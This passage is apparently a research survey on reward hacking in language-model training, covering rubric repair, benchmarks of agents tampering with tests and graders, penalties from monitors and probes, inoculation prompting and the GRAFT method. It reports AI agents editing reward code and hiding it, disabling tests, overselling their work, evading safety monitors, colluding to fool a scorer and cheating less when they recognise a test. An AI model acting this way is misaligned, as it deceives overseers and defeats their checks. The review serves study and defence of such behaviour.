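*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prevents the policy from influencing rubric repairs by finishing them before the policy starts training. One model tries to write a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The revision replaces the old rubric only if it lowers the defective response's score and a reviewing model approves it. For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might accept a response that answers "Paris" but places the city in Asia. The repair adds a check for that error.

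On nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics identified the better answer 77.09% of the time, compared with 73.97% for the best competing method and 70.11% for rubrics written in a single attempt. The repaired rubrics' accuracy fell to 71.69% when the attacking model described possible defects without writing a response, so concrete examples seem to matter. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons.

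However, the attacks come from a prompted model, and a policy may find a different loophole over thousands of rollouts. Yang and colleagues' rubric would not change in response. CARE might be able to repair the new loophole, but the policy's behaviour would then influence the repair.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests generated rubrics but does not offer a way to repair them. Its tasks ask for conclusions that the supplied evidence cannot support, so an honest response has to say that the evidence is insufficient. An attacking model reads the generated rubric and writes a response to exploit it. The attack succeeds if the response makes an unsupported claim and still scores at least as high as an honest one.

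One task was to give the probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, although the evidence included no prevention trials. On one criterion, the generated rubric gave full credit for answering 0.0%, as if the lack of trials meant the drug had no effect. The attacking response scored 100 out of 100, and the honest one scored 36.

Attacks succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on which of eleven models wrote the rubrics. On 45 tasks selected for difficulty, attacks succeeded at least 36% of the time against generated rubrics but never against rubrics based on the benchmark's lists of permitted and prohibited claims. Those lists also determined whether an attack counted as dishonest. The lack of successful attacks therefore shows that a judge can apply a good rubric to these tasks, but not that a developer could easily write one without the lists.

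The measured rates also depend heavily on the model that checks for dishonesty. Qin and colleagues kept the same 45 rubrics, responses and scores from one generator, and the success rate was 33.3%, 75.6% or 66.7% depending only on the checking set-up. The benchmark can reveal specific faults in a rubric, but a single percentage from it is a poor estimate of how often a trained policy would exploit generated rubrics.

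### Graders that retrieve past examples

Yao and colleagues' judge uses lessons from earlier coding tasks to decide which unfinished attempts an agent should continue. A lesson might explain when to trust an agent's claim that it has tested a repair. The system searches for relevant lessons, writes a rubric based on them and scores the attempts. On 500 software problems, this raised the success rate of one model's selected attempts to 67.6%, compared with 63.4% for the best alternative.

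The search uses the text of the attempts as well as the task, so an agent's wording can affect which lessons the judge receives. But the system uses this kind of retrieval only to select attempts, not to train the agent, so no update reinforces wording that brings up lenient lessons. The policy also does not control the check on stored lessons, which keeps a lesson only if it makes the judge's rankings agree better with software test results.

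Yao and colleagues instead prepare a rubric for each reinforcement learning task in advance, using past rollouts with known test results. The trained policy solved 51.6% of problems, compared with 49.7% after training on complete rollouts and their test results, and used about half as many tokens during training. The rubrics and tests ranked pairs of attempts the same way only about 60–65% of the time, so the similar success rates do not show the two rewards are interchangeable.

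Yao and colleagues also describe AMARIS, a system that updates rubrics with diagnoses retrieved from its training history. Its memory could give a policy the kind of delayed influence found in *EvoRubric* and ARBOR. None of these works shows a policy learning to shape the examples or lessons that its grader retrieves.

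## Agents that can change the tests, logs and files used to score them, 2024–2026

A policy that writes its own rubric influences its reward through a channel its designers gave it. Coding agents often have a channel nobody planned, because the files they work on sit beside the tests, logs and scoring scripts that determine their reward. Researchers have measured how often agents exploit this, but most counts lump together two kinds of cheating. An agent that overwrites a test changes the reward context. An agent that finds an answer key and copies it leaves the tests as they were, and the reward comes through the work it hands in:

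- agent → test file → reward
- answer key → agent → submitted answer → reward

Write-protecting the tests blocks only the first route.

### From flattery to editing reward code

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic were the first to demonstrate a language model editing its reward code without being trained to do so. Their paper, *Sycophancy to subterfuge*, describes a curriculum of training environments that allowed increasingly serious forms of cheating. In the first, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks appeared complete. The last environment, used only for testing, gave the model access to a version of its own code, including the part that set its reward.

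The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and hid the tampering in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful made no attempt in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have made about 137 attempts, so chance can't explain the difference.

Training the model to stop flattering users substantially reduced tampering, but the model still tampered more often than one never trained on the curriculum. Adding standard harmlessness training made no significant difference. A developer who found and removed only the most visible misbehaviour would therefore have left some of the tendency to tamper.

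The set-up was artificial, since the researchers rewarded dishonesty on purpose, told the model it was in training and gave it a hidden scratchpad for planning. But a rate of one in 730 is high enough to matter in reinforcement learning. With 256 rollouts per step, such an edit would appear about once every three steps, and training would reinforce it whenever it raised the reward.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, used a setup closer to ordinary training. They trained a large Anthropic model on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. The model learned to hack them, and in later simulations it was willing to tamper with its own reward function and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. It also carried out unauthorised cyberattacks in simulation, which its starting checkpoint never did. The model appeared aligned in evaluations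 without a clear grader, so ordinary behavioural tests would probably have missed the problem. Qi and colleagues consider the run a plausible picture of what training would produce without Anthropic's usual work to prevent hacks. Because they selected vulnerable environments, the run can't show how often normal training has this result.

### How often agents alter what the grader reads

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks such as searching logs, processing data and speeding up programs. Each model attempted 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of up to seven linked tasks. Thaman used fixed rules to search the record of commands and file changes for six kinds of exploit. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms. A check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits.

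The overall exploit rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero but was mostly fine-tuned on examples, had a rate of 0.6%. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, although the two models differ in everything that happened after pretraining. Models with rates near zero did worse on harder versions of the tasks.

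Only one of the six categories is tampering, which covers changes to a verifier, a scoring script or a configuration that affects the score. Another category, sequence manipulation, includes forging a marker that records a step as complete, which falsifies a log. It also includes inventing the result of a step, which is simply false work. A third category is leakage, as in one run where OpenAI's o3 found a grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them. The overall rate is therefore an upper limit on the rate of tampering with the reward context, and the true rate is probably well below it.

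Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) separated the types more cleanly in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* by planting opportunities to hack. They added a simulated file system to 21 text games so that software could record every use of a planted hack, and no judge had to interpret the agent's behaviour. Twelve models played five series of three games in each environment. The table gives the share of series in which a model used the hack at least once.

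| Planted opportunity | Average of 12 models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Read a hidden solution | 12.7% | 0%, 56.3% |
| Exploit a bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 8%, 50% |
| Read the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0%, 60% |
| Write into the opponent's instructions | 3.8% | 0%, 31.4% |

Only the last hack changes what another party reads, and it was by far the rarest. Seven of the twelve models never used it. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounts for more than two thirds of the average rate, which would be about 1.3% without it. The other party is an opponent rather than a grader, so the result is indirect evidence about reward tampering. A model's overall rate does not reliably predict this behaviour. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest overall rate, 28.5%, but never wrote into its opponent's instructions.

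Two other benchmarks apply similar ideas to programming. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) separately detects hard-coded answers and edits to test files. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable hacks in a widely used set of terminal and coding tasks.

### Real coding sessions

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, set out to measure how often agents do something similar in ordinary work, without planted opportunities. The study, done for Transluce, an organisation that studies AI behaviour, covered about 8,600 sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents. Zhang used a language-model judge to detect two behaviours. "Monitor evasion" means weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission, for example by disabling tests. "Overselling" means presenting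 work as more complete or better checked than it is. The judge rated a case as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences.

| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

Monitor evasion resembles tampering more closely than overselling does, because users rely on tests and reviews roughly as training relies on a grader. Overselling misleads the person who reads the agent's report without interfering with the checks. SWE-chat contained roughly 95 severe cases of monitor evasion and 86 of overselling. Neither rate generalizes to other settings, since both behaviors were nearly absent from Transluce's own sessions. Zhang also warns against comparing models, because each one handled a different, non-random part of the data.

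Public complaints are a weaker source. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. A classifier labelled 45 of them (1.2%) as test tampering. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many sessions produced no report, so the percentage doesn't measure how often agents tamper with tests.

### Whether the newest models cheat less

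In December 2026, news outlets reported that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than rival models. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and averages each model's cheating rate over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, all tested in November 2026.

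Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Faisal also reports scores of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 14.1% for the older Claude Opus 5. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These results support the claim that at least one developer's models have improved, but recent models don't always have low rates. The small differences near the top are also uncertain, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

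Gray Swan also counts as cheating more than tampering with the scorer. It includes reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using. A fall in the total could therefore mean that agents tampered less or that they handled other people's files more carefully.

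### How much the count depends on what agents are told

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports higher cheating rates for the same models on a different benchmark, which is still in development. The average rates were about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5, compared with 4.1% for both in Gray Swan's tests. Both sets of numbers could be right, because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ.

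In one environment with a planted opportunity to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of rollouts. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the effect is general, a model that recognises a test will cheat less there than in use, and recent models may be better at recognising tests.

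How often models cheat also depends on how hard it is to succeed honestly. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they could beat only by cheating. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game environment in 88% of runs and never won a normal game, while the earlier o1-preview attempted hacks in 36% of 123 runs. In Roth and colleagues' games, too, most models hacked more often as the honest task became harder.

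Explicitly forbidding cheating reduces it but does not eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 attempts. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with no instruction about cheating to 8.5% with the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under the stricter wording. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the evaluation's infrastructure, so the behaviour closer to tampering was harder to discourage. Roth and colleagues also found that forbidding hacks made them less frequent but did not stop them entirely.

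Agents can disregard a prohibition after seeing other agents' records. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, when their team's shared record was still empty. After seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. Among agents that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected, 34% cheated.

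The habit also carried over to new tasks, even when the record there was empty: 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. A log can thus spread cheating just because other agents read it, even if it has no influence on the reward. Labelling the cheat as rejected doesn't stop this if agents can still see the record.

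### Keeping the grader out of reach

The most direct remedy is to put the tests, scoring code and logs where the agent can't write to them. In a causal diagram, this removes the arrow from the agent's actions to the reward context, so the agent no longer has an instrumental control incentive over the tests.

Thaman's benchmark uses hidden data to check answers outside the agent's sandbox, so editing a verifier inside the sandbox doesn't affect that check. Agents could still benefit from copying a leaked answer, so Thaman also tested further restrictions, including hiding the grader's files from the agent. Together with other simple changes, this lowered the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents completed as many tasks as before. With the answer file removed, o3 solved the log task without cheating.

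The result is good evidence that isolation helps, because only the environment changed. It also shows why developers have to consider read access as well as write access. Removing write access stops an agent from changing the tests, but an agent that can read the grader's answers can still use them to improve its submission.

Real evaluation systems give agents many ways to influence their own scores. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) identify eight recurring flaws from past incidents, turn them into a checklist for benchmark designers, and use coding agents to audit existing benchmarks. They argue that benchmarks should be secure by design. An overlooked connection can make a system unsafe even when its diagram looks safe. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026,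 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another worked together on ways to fool or tamper with a benchmark's automated scorer.

Isolation also can't cover everything a grader reads, because the agent has to write the program under test and any report about it. A developer can record the agent's commands with independent software and rerun tests from a clean copy, but false statements in the submission still reach the grader.

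### Penalising what a monitor flags

When developers can't close an opening, they can try to make using it unprofitable. A monitor reads each rollout and the training software subtracts a penalty from the reward of those it flags. This leaves the route through the tests intact and adds a second one:

- rollout → monitor's verdict → penalty → reward

The policy can now raise its reward by hacking less, or by hacking in ways the monitor misses.

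*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares such interventions in three environments, with ten training runs for each set-up. The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small model, which answered without written reasoning. In the coding environment, it could redefine the function that ran its tests, and so change the inputs its reward was conditioned on. In the other two, it could exploit the reward without changing those inputs, by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis in one and padding a biography with invented facts in the other.

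A correct program earned 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and so did a successful hack. Suppose the penalty is 3 and the monitor is right with probability a, whether the rollout is honest or not. If honest attempts always compile and succeed with probability p, the expected rewards are

$$\text{hacking: } 3.5 - 3a \qquad\qquad \text{honest work: } 3p + 0.5 - 3(1-a)$$

With p = 0.35 and a = 0.9, hacking earns 0.8 and honest work 1.25, the figures that Wong and colleagues give. Honest work pays better whenever

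$$a > 1 - \frac{p}{2}$$

The monitor must then be right more than 82.5% of the time. This threshold rises to 90% if the policy solves 20% of the problems and falls to about 76% if it solves 49%.

The calculation assumes that the monitor's mistakes are random. Wong and colleagues created monitors with random errors by flipping a share of the true labels. Those with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate. A real monitor makes the same mistake on similar rollouts, so the policy can learn which kinds of hack go unpunished. With ordinary penalties from real monitors, most training runs still ended in hacking.

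One type of real monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. At first, the policy increasingly used hacks that the probe already misjudged. Later, its activations shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores, even though training used no information about the probe except the penalty. This second change is more worrying because it could make other tools for reading activations less reliable.

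The other type was a language-model judge. Four judges scored about the same on a test before training, but the more capable ones tended to remain more reliable during training. The policy solved 19.4% of problems after training with GLM 5.1 as the judge and 12.7% after training with a version of Qwen3. In three runs with the Qwen3 judge, that judge's accuracy on the policy's output dropped by 43%. The accuracy of three judges not used in training also dropped, by 30% to 34%, so a second judge would have been a weak check.

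Small or rare penalties had no effect on the hacking. Larger ones suppressed it more often but increased the policy's incentive to change its activations. At the highest weight, with a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended with a policy that produced only wrong answers.

Wong and colleagues also tried screening, which drops flagged rollouts from training instead of subtracting a penalty from their reward. Screening with probes prevented the shift in activations, but the policy still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Screening with judges brought no benefit.

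Even without a monitor, easier problems led to less hacking. Every run on the hardest set ended in hacking, compared with 60% on the easiest. The formula can't explain this difference, because without a monitor hacking always earns at least as much reward as honest work. Under GRPO, however, a hack is reinforced less when many of the honest attempts in its group also earn full reward, as Lyu, Zhao and Qin found with judges.

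In the medical environment, a more sensitive monitor, easier problems and either a better judge or screening reduced sycophancy by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography environment, the improved judge reduced hallucination by 86 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9. Wong and colleagues tuned the design in one environment and then applied it to two others, so the gains probably don't depend on a single loophole. However, these successes involved models that exploited the reward without altering it. The researchers also studied only one small model and loopholes they already knew about, and they stress that no method fully prevented hacking without reducing performance somewhat.

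### Telling the policy that it may cheat

Inoculation prompting takes almost the opposite approach. During training, the developer tells the policy in the prompt that the exploit is allowed, or even asks for it, and then removes this text before deployment. The developer hopes the policy will learn to hack only when it has permission.

The policy gradient makes the idea easier to follow. If the policy picks option k from several alternatives, one update changes that option's score in proportion to

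$$R\,(1 - \pi(k))$$

where π(k) is the probability it already gave the option. If a hack had a probability of 0.05 under the ordinary prompt and permission raises this to 0.90, the factor in brackets falls from 0.95 to 0.10. Each hack then causes a smaller change in the model, and the change happens in the presence of a sentence that won't be there later. On the other hand, the policy hacks more often during training, so there are more such updates.

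With inoculation, the agent can still earn reward by tampering with the tests, and does so freely during training. Inoculation only weakens the effect of that reward on behaviour under ordinary prompts. It needs no monitor during training, so the policy has none to learn to evade. Results are mixed. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried several inoculation prompts and found that even the strongest reduced hacking without eliminating it. Qi and colleagues recommend testing environments for loopholes and monitoring training transcripts, and using techniques like inoculation to limit the damage from hacks that those measures miss.

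### GRAFT

Ward and colleagues propose a different use for an imperfect monitor. Their method, GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), keeps the reward for rollouts that the monitor flags but confines what the model learns from them to parameters that the developer later deletes.

The pretrained model stays frozen, and training changes only two sets of new neurons, called adapters. One is for behaviour worth keeping and the other for behaviour to discard. Both are active while the policy attempts a task. If the monitor flags the rollout, the update changes only the disposable adapter, with twice the usual weight. Otherwise, it changes both. After training, the developer removes the disposable adapter. To help the model still work after this removal, the other adapter also trains by itself, alongside the main task, in an "anchor" environment that ideally offers no hacks.

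GRAFT also excludes flagged rollouts from the group average that GRPO uses to calculate advantages. In the earlier example, six honest rollouts score 0.5 and two hacks score 1.0. Suppose the monitor catches only one of the hacks.

| Method | Honest rollouts | Flagged hack | Missed hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | −0.58 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Penalty of 1 | 0 | −2.00 | +2.00 |
| Screening | −0.41 | no update | +2.45 |
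| GRAFT, adapter to keep | −0.33 | no update | +1.98 |
| GRAFT, disposable adapter | −0.33 | +1.98, doubled | +1.98 |

The screening figures apply only if the software recalculates the mean and standard deviation from the seven remaining rollouts. Every method in the table reinforces the missed hack, and under GRAFT the hack affects the adapter that the developer keeps. Any benefit must therefore come from how training proceeds over many steps.

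Ward and colleagues suggest three ways this could happen. First, a policy that keeps earning reward from detectable hacks has less to gain from trying others. Second, if the disposable adapter has made hacking in general more likely, a missed hack causes a smaller update, as with inoculation prompting. Third, the update may mostly strengthen features the disposable adapter already has. The main experiment fits the first explanation, but the evidence for the other two is limited.

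That experiment used Qwen3-8B on number puzzles where the model returned both a solution and the function that tested it, so the model could change its own test. The researchers first fine-tuned the model so that 4.7% of its rollouts contained a hack, which made exploration more consistent. Their monitor detected one of three kinds of hack perfectly and never detected the other two.

With a penalty, the model stopped using the detectable hack but used an undetected one in about 26% of rollouts. A developer relying on the monitor would have concluded that the model wasn't hacking. With GRAFT, the model hacked in up to 38% of rollouts during training, almost entirely in the detectable way. Deleting the disposable adapter reduced all hacking to nearly zero. On a version of the puzzles without opportunities to hack, the finished model solved about 16 percentage points more than the starting model,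 and the best alternative did about as well.

Routing the updates was essential. When both adapters learned from every rollout and the researchers then deleted one, the model still hacked about 22% of the time. Models trained with inoculation prompting hacked more and solved fewer puzzles than those trained with GRAFT, but they did as well in a variant where only half the prompts allowed hacks.

A similar pattern appeared in six toy environments with a model of 135 million parameters. In one, the model earned a bonus for using any of four filler words, but the monitor could detect only three. When trained with a penalty, the model learned to use the fourth all the time. GRAFT left less hacking than the alternatives across these environments. However, the anchor training here also used some penalties, so the monitor wasn't entirely separate from the reward.

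A larger test used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates fixed examples and has no reward to pursue. Half the examples for Qwen3-32B contained hacks, and the researchers labelled a fifth of those. On 99 held-out coding tasks with a prompt that asked for hacks, the GRAFT model produced none, while the untrained model and one trained on perfectly filtered data each hacked in about 30% of tasks. Ward and colleagues point out that ignoring such an instruction isn't necessarily desirable, but the result shows how thoroughly the deletion can suppress a behaviour. With an ordinary prompt, models trained with most methods hacked in fewer than 5% of tasks, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run.

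GRAFT leaves the incentive to tamper in place during training, because the policy can still increase its reward by changing its tests. The method stops the reward for a detected hack from affecting the parameters that remain in use. For hacks that the monitor misses, it at best weakens this effect. In the main version, the monitor's verdict doesn't enter the reward, so the policy gets no extra reward for fooling the monitor.

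That separation can keep the policy from learning the intended task. If the policy comes to hack in every rollout, it never produces the intended behaviour, so training can't reinforce it. Some useful skills may also end up in the disposable adapter and be lost when it is removed. Without anchor training, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of the six toy environments, although anchor training made no significant difference on the number puzzles.

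Ward and colleagues chose settings where penalties were known to fail, so the comparison doesn't show how often a developer would be better off with GRAFT. Their reinforcement learning experiments used single responses, models of at most 8 billion parameters, and simple rules as monitors. Nobody has tested GRAFT in reinforcement learning with a language-model judge as the monitor, or on an agent that edits files over many steps.
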